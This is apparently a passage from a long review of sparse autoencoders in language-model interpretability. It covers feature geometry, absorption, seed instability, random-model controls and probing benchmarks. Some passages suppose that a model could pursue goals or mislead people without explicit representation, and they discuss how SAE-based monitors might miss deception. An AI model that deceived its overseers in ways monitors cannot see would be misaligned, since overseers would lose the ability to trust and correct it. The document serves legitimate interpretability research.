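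This shows only that such a thing is possible. AlphaZero's search is a separate piece of code, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He was more concerned about goals. A bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes without representing that aim anywhere. If a model can pursue a goal or mislead people in the same way, researchers could inspect every latent, find nothing alarming and still be wrong about the model. Smith's argument is much less of a problem for anyone using SAEs to find examples of worrying behaviour, since an explicit representation of deception is worth finding even if other kinds of deception are tacit.

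### Weekdays in a circle

One commenter asked what experiment could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that researchers could look for a structure that clearly has a function in the model but does not fit the picture of separate directions. He thought Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same for the months.

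A circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, day *d* sits at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

Neither coordinate represents a concept by itself. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so that coordinate alone can't tell them apart. With both coordinates, a model can add four days to any weekday by rotating its point four sevenths of the way around the circle. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for sums of this kind. They had used SAEs to help find the circles, so their result is stronger evidence against a theory about latents than against SAEs themselves.

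Supporters could respond by widening the definition of a feature to include circles. A July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, credited this research with showing that some of the company's writing on linear representations had been unclear, and raised the question of what "feature" should mean. Smith was wary of saving the hypothesis by making the definition vaguer, because the strong version's main virtue was that evidence could count against it. The strong version also seems to predict that SAEs should converge on one correct set of features once they are wide enough, but Smith knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models.

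He still thought the research on SAEs had been good science. The theory of superposition gave reason to expect that something like an SAE would recover interpretable directions, and SAEs then did. He later wrote that he should have been more confident in his criticism.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq's worry applies even to a model that computes with directions. An SAE is trained only on the activations at one layer, and it learns whatever structure describes them concisely. Chughtai and Bushnaq called this structure the features of the activations, as distinct from the features of the model, which its later computations use. They gave four examples of how the two sets may differ.

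In the simplest example, a model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, which always lie on a complicated curve in the training data, but the model treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will still find the curve and may take it for something the model has learned. Real text reflects far more regularities of the world than any model can learn to use, and many of them will leave traces in the model's activations.

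In another example, the model does use the curve, and an SAE can approximate it with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Chughtai and Bushnaq noted that an SAE on GPT-2's first layer does this with the signal that marks each token's position in the text. Suppose an SAE divides such a curve into 500 stretches, while the model uses 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely in the few places that matter for its computation. Most of the 500 latents will match nothing in the model, and the activations alone don't show which parts of the curve are important.

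The colour-and-shape example shows how the sparsity penalty can favour the wrong answer. A model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn the two colours and the two shapes, or it could learn the four combinations. If colour and shape each add a direction of length one, at right angles to each other, a red square looks like this:

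| | Combinations | Colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the SAE | 4 | 4 |
| Active for a red square | "red square" | "red" and "square" |
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strengths | 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 1.41λ | 2λ |

The combined latent has strength 1.41, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of one. In the earlier cookbook example, a lower λ made the SAE switch to separate latents because the combined latent left an error. Here both separate and combined latents rebuild the activation perfectly, so the combined latents give a lower loss at every λ above zero. JumpReLU and TopK are also biased towards combined latents, since they favour fewer active latents.

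SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, an SAE needs nine latents for the combinations but only six for the separate features, so it will do better to learn the separate ones. One of the authors made this point in the comments, but added that the model might still be using the combinations. The activations at one layer can't show that the model uses whichever set is sparser.

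The last example is a layer of ten neurons that takes a number *x* and approximates its square. Each neuron computes a ReLU, and the next layer adds up their outputs with fixed weights. For inputs from 0 to 10, this would work:

$$x^2 \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \dots + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9)$$

If *x* is 3, the neurons output 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and the weighted sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If *x* is 2.5, the sum is 6.5, close to the correct 6.25. The next layer uses only this sum, which corresponds to one direction in the ten-dimensional space of outputs, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the next layer. An SAE is trained on the ten outputs but not the weights, so it learns to reconstruct all ten. Chughtai and Bushnaq expected it to return several directions, probably none of them the one for *x*².

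In a single small layer, researchers could just look at the weights. The thought experiment therefore has 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each. The average neuron would take part in twenty functions, and the directions would overlap. An SAE might then find many latents that seem to make sense, because each is active during a particular task, but interact with the next layer in a hopelessly complicated way.

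### Would the wrong features still be useful?

One commenter called these good criticisms that didn't justify the title. A layer's activation contains everything the model needs from that point on to make its prediction, so it is a sensible place to start. Another commenter agreed that the examples were suggestive and asked whether they were meant to be more than that. Most interpretability researchers were betting that they could decompose each layer separately and then merge or adjust the results, for which a roughly correct SAE would be enough. One author agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said they had therefore written "may be doomed" in the title instead of "is doomed".

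In a longer exchange about what people want from an SAE, a commenter argued that a latent for red squares still reveals that the model represents "red" and "square". The influence of "red" on later layers should equal the combined influence of red squares and red circles, so adding those up would recover it. On this view, the researcher's job is to translate the model's own language, and more than one translation can be correct.

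One of the authors replied that the same defence would work for neurons. A list of every neuron's output describes the activation perfectly, which no SAE does, and every feature is some combination of neurons. The hard part is finding the right combinations, and researchers who have to study the model's later computation to find them have conceded that the activations weren't enough. The commenter answered that SAEs, unlike neurons, are meant to find concepts people can understand. The commenter thought even an awkwardly divided set of such concepts would be very valuable, but wasn't sure that SAEs provide one.

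Both have a point, and which matters more depends on the goal. A latent for one kind of weapon in one kind of text is a useful clue for someone who wants to know whether a model represents weapons at all. But having to combine a hundred latents is a serious problem for someone who wants to remove the concept or explain a decision that depends on it, because missing a few could leave the behaviour in place.

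Several people suggested testing latents by intervening on them. If changing a latent has no effect on the output, it probably reflects structure in the data that the model doesn't use. This test would catch the unused curve in the first example. It works less well for colours and shapes, because amplifying "red square" does affect what the model does with red things. One reply noted that a latent pointing in nearly the right direction will also have nearly the right effect, and that researchers often don't know exactly what effect the right latent should have.

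### Do real models use curves?

By 2026, researchers had found curved structures in language models for many concepts besides weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how SAEs handle these structures. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. Most of the paper's authors worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

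They distinguished three outcomes. In compact capture, a few latents serve as shared coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, each latent covers its own small piece. Dilution falls between these, with many latents covering overlapping pieces and no small group accounting for the shape. The team first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active latents. Compact capture worked best at about four active latents, which matched the way the team had mixed the data, and got worse with fewer or more.

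The team then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. The SAEs needed far more latents to rebuild each shape than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature, where one latent has the label "Cold weather and its effects" and another is about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the model places temperatures along a line from cold to hot.

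This closely resembles Chughtai and Bushnaq's curve with 500 stretches. Bhalla and colleagues proposed grouping the latents afterwards. Latents that cover neighbouring pieces may point in very different directions, so the team looked instead at which ones fire together, or avoid firing together, more than their individual firing rates would explain. The team recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias from these patterns alone, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. But many latents respond to several things at once, which muddles the patterns, and the team called the method "a workaround, not a solution".

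The paper also tries to explain earlier disappointing results with SAEs. If an SAE can divide a curve in many equally good ways, two training runs will return different latents. Pushing an activation along one latent's direction moves it off the curve, which could be why steering is often unreliable. Latents that make sense only as a group will be hard to label one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues concluded that many negative findings came from reading latents as single concepts, not from a failure of the SAEs. This is plausible, but it doesn't give engineers a working monitor. The explanation would be more convincing if groups of latents succeeded at the practical tasks where single latents had failed.

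The first of the four examples also raised the question of whether the model uses the curve at all. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one value to the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle more closely and reached a different conclusion. They moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, early enough for the rest of the model to process the change. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, as though the model had seven separate states. The change was smooth only when they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains.

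Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model stores anything between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday towards the day before, which suggested that the circle tracks continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw the shift too, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When they moved an activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to complete a sentence with an hour, the predicted hour changed by about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly produced activations that were closer to the centre but still in line with one of the days.

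The result could make weekdays easier for an SAE, since one latent for each day would miss nothing between the days. But the seven points still lie in calendar order around a circle, so they don't fit the simplest version of the strong feature hypothesis, in which they would be seven unrelated directions. The result is also a reason not to replace SAEs with methods that look for smooth curves, because researchers can draw a smooth curve through any seven points. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete to begin with, and leave colour and other continuous concepts for future work.

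It is also uncertain whether models use the circle to do arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 report that Llama 3 8B uses the circle for such sums. If the newer finding holds up, the best-known counterexample to one-dimensional features may partly be a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use for arithmetic.

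### Decomposing the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq thought the remedy was to give the method more information about what the model does with its activations. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's computation, gets some of this information because its training uses both the layer's input and its output. Researchers can also train SAEs end to end, judging each reconstruction by its effect on the model's final output. A crosscoder decomposes several layers together.

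None of these methods fully solves the problem. One commenter imagined a layer that only rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data happen to lie on a curve. A transcoder would still break the curve into pieces and learn to predict the rotated pieces from the originals, even though the rotation doesn't depend on the curve. The same commenter saw no reason why adding layers should make a method learn features for colours and shapes rather than for their combinations. The authors agreed that standard transcoders and crosscoders have problems similar to those of ordinary SAEs, but still considered them a step in the right direction.

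A more radical option is to split a network's weights into simple circuits and infer the features from the directions those circuits read from and write to. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq gave another reason to find the circuits before the features. He imagined a model that represents a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, each of which is an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants. Others use an attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal could trigger someone's allergy. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, each of which is an ordinary direction.

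No SAE can represent both the animals and the attributes correctly. The animals alone add up to the full activation, and so do the attributes, so including both gives a sum twice as large as the activation. An SAE could include everything at half strength, but a circuit that uses "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from fifty attributes. An SAE with only the animals would give the allergy circuit up to a thousand connections, while one with only the attributes would give every fact about elephants fifty. Bushnaq thought this would be very common, because he saw no particular reason for different circuits in a model to share one set of features.

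Lucius Bushnaq's critics doubted that such a model has a concept of an elephant at all. In a reply collected in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, a user called chanind said that the animals were only bundles of attributes and that an SAE should learn the attributes. Adam Newgas proposed testing this by fine-tuning the model to learn how many points animals' names score in Scrabble. New circuits might then recognise an elephant partly by its score, while the old circuit for "afraid of mice" would still check for something big and grey, so the circuits would not share a single concept of an elephant. Bushnaq called this a good example of a problem to watch for, but said that his own argument would also work if half the dimensions identified the animal and only the other half described it.

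Weights are also harder to decompose than activations because there are far more of them. One commenter pointed out that weights don't show what a circuit is about. A classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and researchers have to look at the data and the activations it produces to find out.

Apollo published a first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on 25 January 2025, less than three weeks after the "doomed" post. When a reader called it the most exciting research in the field since SAEs, Lee Sharkey agreed, provided it could be made more robust and scaled up, which he thought it could (*All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*). It had not displaced SAEs by April 2026, at least for Bhalla and colleagues, who still thought grouping an SAE's latents after training was the best option until someone developed a better method.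 Goodfire said it was working on new architectures designed to find curved structures directly.

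## What faults did researchers find in trained sparse autoencoders?

Researchers also looked for faults in trained SAEs by comparing them with the original model, other SAEs and random controls. Some faults proved less serious than they first seemed, and newer designs have reduced others.

### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much an SAE's reconstruction errors affect a model's predictions. Gurnee compared each error with a random error of the same size. In the cookbook example, where the reconstruction was 0.5 away from the true activation, this would mean moving the activation by 0.5 in a random direction. On 2 million tokens of text, the SAE's errors in GPT-2's residual stream changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did, depending on the layer. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something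 the model needs.

The comparison was too harsh. As Gurnee had acknowledged, real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a push in a random direction may do unusually little. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is also a mixture of features. Pushes in these directions generally changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, though this varied by layer. The SAE's errors are therefore probably no worse than other realistic errors, but they still affect the model's predictions.

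Loss recovered can make this damage look smaller than it is, because it compares it with the damage from removing the activation entirely. One forum commenter imagined a model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 with the SAE's reconstruction, and to 13 with the activation removed. The SAE recovers 10/11, or 91%, of the loss, but the model has become far worse. Another commenter looked at SAEs that raised GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to as much as 3.6. That is roughly the gap in loss between two Pythia models, one with seven times as many parameters as the other.

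Making an SAE larger doesn't eliminate its reconstruction error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error. They suspected that this half contains features the SAE hasn't learned, and that the SAE introduces some of the rest.

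### Missing concepts

Anthropic's largest SAE, which had 34 million latents, lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs. It also lacked counterparts to some latents found in a smaller SAE. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong user who had trained SAEs with another team took 22 safety-related latents from Anthropic's SAE with 1 million latents and looked for related ones in the largest. Seven had a counterpart, including one for biological weapons. Fifteen did not, including one for the steps in building a nuclear weapon and one for friends betraying each other. The check was rough, since one person matched the latents by their short descriptions.

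SAEs may miss many rare concepts, because learning a common feature reduces the total error more than learning a rare one does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common features.

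When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. Real activations may be easier or harder than these artificial ones. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild most of an activation while missing most of its features. SAEs also do worst on rare concepts, which is a problem for anyone searching for a rare and dangerous one.

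### Splitting, absorption and composition

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied latents that detect the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE, "starts with L" had split into a latent for lowercase *l* and another for capital *L*. Chanin and colleagues didn't think such splitting was necessarily a problem, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

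Other splits make less sense. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes SAEs that split a binary property across ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of examples with nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained from different random seeds or on different data split the property more similarly than chance would explain, so the splits were not just noise.

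Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding error, as with the red squares in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example, but here the general latent misses a word it should fire on, for no apparent reason.

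Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

They then checked that the "short" latent served the same function as the other latent in Gemma 2 2B. Its direction had only about a fifth as much in common with "starts with S" as the other latent's did, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off made no significant difference.

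Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. They considered their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. Absorption could also affect a latent for deception, which might activate on most lies but not on one particular kind. The texts that activate it would not reveal this gap.

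Composition occurs when one latent combines several concepts that a person would separate. Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that a first SAE had learned, and the second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Researchers estimate how common composition is by measuring how closely each latent's direction resembles its nearest neighbour's (*Tree SAE*, 2026). A high average similarity suggests that many latents contain the same information.

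### Latents that don't match their labels

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to this practice, using the Golden Gate Bridge latent as its main example. The post compares that label to calling water "the drowning liquid". At least 90% of the latent's activations were weak, and by Anthropic's own automated ratings, the typical text that activated it had nothing to do with the bridge.

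The objection matters less for Anthropic's steering experiment, which used very high strengths, where the label fits well. But someone who used the latent for code errors as an alarm would get many false positives. Raising the threshold to avoid these would make the alarm miss some real errors.

Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, also thought the latents were "leaky" at low strengths, with some firing on irrelevant text and others firing too weakly on relevant text. Anthropic had suggested several explanations, including that strength might reflect the model's confidence, or that a latent might fire weakly on related things, as when the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on other San Francisco landmarks. Joseph Bloom, who had published SAEs for GPT-2, replied to Burget that the SAE could be correctly measuring messy information in the model itself. He also thought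 weak activations might contribute little to the reconstruction.

Burget was also puzzled by a latent labelled "Rwanda" that didn't fire on the word "Rwanda". Researchers call this low sensitivity, and the usual label tests can miss it because they start from texts that do activate the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent.

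Researchers tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents did well, but of 1,347 with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good enough, people compared some of those that had failed to activate the latent with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the latent.

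Those 82 latents are only 6% of the group, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded latents that fired too rarely or needed a long context, which left about a fifth of their sample. They acknowledged that this filtering may have favoured simpler latents. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, so training a larger SAE to find missing concepts may make the latents less reliable. Absorption explains some cases of low sensitivity, but not necessarily all.

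### Different seeds and different data

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an SAE discovers the model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched each latent in one with a latent in the other. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both similar enough to those of its match. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. When they compared nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

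Many latents without a match in another training run had good explanations, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. Larger SAEs overlapped less, the opposite of what one would expect if SAEs converged on one correct set of features. The older ReLU design was more consistent across runs than TopK. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

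Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that vary between runs matter less than the others. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This share was much higher than in the earlier study, but the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

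As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each SAE divided that part differently, much as Bhalla and colleagues expected SAEs to divide a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often. These SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

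SAEs can also miss useful information in a model because of the text they are trained on. DeepMind had trained its original SAEs for a Gemma chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that further training on real chats closed about half of the gap between these SAEs and a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. The chat model was the same throughout, so the information was already there when the original SAEs were trained.

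### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives, since several of their methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It illustrates the problem with a neuroscience experiment in which standard statistical methods found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to pictures of people in social situations.

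LessWrong users had already debated the comparison after Heap, Lawson and colleagues released *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe the latents and tested the descriptions. In many settings, the latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. In a control where each token received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

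One user asked how much to conclude from this "dead salmon" result, given that SAEs made up about half of mechanistic interpretability. A commenter attributed the result to the scoring, because a random model still gives each token its own pattern of activity. An SAE can therefore learn latents that fire on a single token, which are the easiest to describe. The commenter checked a few of the paper's latents from random models, and all were of this kind. The commenter had also found a latent in a trained model that tracked a token's position, and didn't expect to find a similar one in a random model. Anthropic's 2023 test on a shuffled copy of its model had given a similar result.

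Another commenter wasn't surprised, because Chughtai and Bushnaq had argued that SAEs learn the structure of the data. A third commenter thought the result should hardly affect anyone who already had doubts about SAEs.

Heap and colleagues' own data support the first commenter. In trained models, but not random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. They claimed only that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

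Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They kept either its encoder or its latents' directions at random starting values, or let the directions move only a limited distance, and trained everything else as usual. On real activations, these restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
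| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest match on reconstruction and descriptions came from the SAEs whose directions could still turn during training, by up to 37 degrees each. This result means that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. It doesn't show that learned directions are worthless, because turns of up to 37 degrees leave a lot of room for learning.

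### Latents that fire too often

Some latents in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and it is often unclear what they represent. In DeepMind's March 2025 post, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith traced the problem to L0, which depends only on how often latents fire on average. If one latent fires on half of all tokens and another never fires, L0 is the same as if each fired on a quarter. An SAE can therefore have a few latents that fire very often, as long as others fire rarely enough to compensate.

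Their solution was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. If latent *i* fires on a share *ω<sub>i</sub>* of tokens, the new penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where *ω*<sub>0</sub> sets the rate at which the extra term starts to matter. With *ω*<sub>0</sub> at 0.1 and λ at 1, the uneven pair costs 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3.0. The even pair costs 2 × 0.25 × (1 + 2.5) = 1.75, so training now favours the even pair.

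The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The team then weighted each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent fired, because thousands of simple latents could raise an unweighted average even if a few frequent, incomprehensible ones did all the reconstruction. The new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted measure.

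One commenter called the penalty ad hoc. The usual sparsity loss has a mathematical rationale because it relates to describing activations as briefly as possible, but the commenter saw no such reason to penalise an uneven spread of firing rates. The frequently active latents might be the axes of a multidimensional feature. Such a feature would be active often, and each axis would look meaningless on its own. Breaking these latents up could improve the scores while making the SAE represent the model's features less accurately.

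The authors agreed that this was plausible and said they had already raised the concern in their post, which the commenter admitted missing. They had published the penalty as an idea for others to build on, without claiming that it was better. One of them added that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what people care about, and the experiments on random models give good reason for that doubt.

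### Matryoshka SAEs

The repair that has received the most credit is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bart Bussmann and colleagues presented it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Like an ordinary SAE, it has to rebuild the activation using all its latents, but it also has to do so using smaller, nested sets of them. For example, training might require the first 1,000 latents to rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, and likewise the first 4,000 and all 16,000.

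This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 latents and "short" comes later. When the SAE reconstructs the activation for "short" from only the first 1,000, it can't use the "short" latent, so leaving "starts with S" off would increase the error. In an artificial test with general and specific features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption but the Matryoshka SAE did not.

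Matryoshka SAEs also did well on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs on Gemma 2 2B, and their reconstruction was competitive. Smith and colleagues called the design an optimistic sign, though they were turning to other research.

But the nested structure doesn't ensure that an SAE finds the same latents in every training run or at every level of sparsity, and the extra reconstructions take more computing power. The Matryoshka SAE also still missed concepts, and was one of the three SAEs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the artificial features in Korznikov and colleagues' uneven test. It found slightly more of the moderately common features than the other two but missed some of the most common ones.

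Researchers were still working on absorption in May 2026, when *Tree SAE* proposed another hierarchical design. It measures absorption with the same first-letter tasks that Chanin and colleagues used. These tasks are convenient because anyone can list the words that start with S. No such list exists for deception, so it is much harder to check whether a fix that works for spelling also works for deception.

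## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

An SAE that misses some concepts and mislabels others could still be the best tool for a particular task. Finding out requires testing it against the alternatives, which few researchers had done by late 2024. Two who did so first got a positive result, then overturned that result within a few months using a stronger comparison.

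### "Absolutely something!"

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels published their first result, from a two-week project Neel Nanda had proposed, on LessWrong as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They didn't expect SAEs to help when clean data are plentiful, because an ordinary probe can use everything in an activation, while an SAE loses some of it. But an activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 numbers, and their SAE had only 193 active latents on an average token. If those latents match meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses just a few of them (a sparse SAE probe) should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

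They collected over 60 datasets of texts, each labeled "yes" or "no" on a question such as whether the text is spam or whether ChatGPT wrote it. For each dataset, they found the 100 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on those. They compared this classifier with the best of five standard methods by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

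Across all datasets and training sizes, the SAE probes won 27% of comparisons. With fewer than 34 training examples they won 35%, but their losses at those sizes were also the largest. The SAE probes did best when some of the training labels were deliberately flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, they beat logistic regression, the simplest baseline, on more than 40% of datasets, and with more flipped they won on over 60%. They showed no advantage when one answer was much rarer than the other or when the test data differed in kind from the training data. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

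A method that wins 27% of the time is useful only to someone who can tell in advance which cases it will win. Kantamneni and Engels also used the test data to make choices, which nobody can do in practice. They tried SAEs of several sizes and kept the one that beat the baselines most often on the test data. They also used the test data to pick the best of the five baselines. The first choice favors the SAEs and the second favors the baselines, and it is hard to say which had the larger effect.

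### What would an SAE add to the toolkit?

They later added a note at the top of the post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used 113 datasets and a new design called the "quiver of arrows", in which the arrows are the methods a practitioner could use. The design measures how much the practitioner gains from having one more method.

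For each dataset, the researchers trained the five baselines, trying ten settings for each. They compared the results on validation data, which are examples held back from training, and kept the winner. Then they measured the winner's AUC on separate test data that had played no part in the choice. Finally, they repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. If *B* is the set of baselines, *S* the set of SAE probes, and *m*(*X*) the method in a set *X* with the best validation score, the value of the SAE probes is

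$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{test}\big(m(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{test}\big(m(B)\big)$$

Three invented datasets show why this can disagree with a count of wins:

| | Best baseline: validation, test | SAE probe: validation, test | Choice with both available | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.91 | Baseline | 0 |
| B | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.82 | SAE probe | +0.04 |
| C | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.71 | SAE probe | −0.05 |

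The SAE probe does better on the test data for A and B but not C. The practitioner can't see the test scores, so they choose between probes using validation scores. This leads them to reject the SAE probe on A, where it does better, and choose it on C, where it does worse. On average, having the SAE leaves them slightly worse off.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection method chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and 19 ratios of "yes" to "no" examples. The method chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average score did not improve meaningfully at any size or ratio.

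The design only works when the validation data resemble the test data, and they don't when labels are wrong or the test data come from a different source. For those two conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both. The result with wrong labels is nearly the opposite of the one in the first post. The new study used more datasets and an SAE with 16,000 latents instead of a million, and it averaged the scores instead of counting wins. It isn't clear which of these changes was responsible for the different result.

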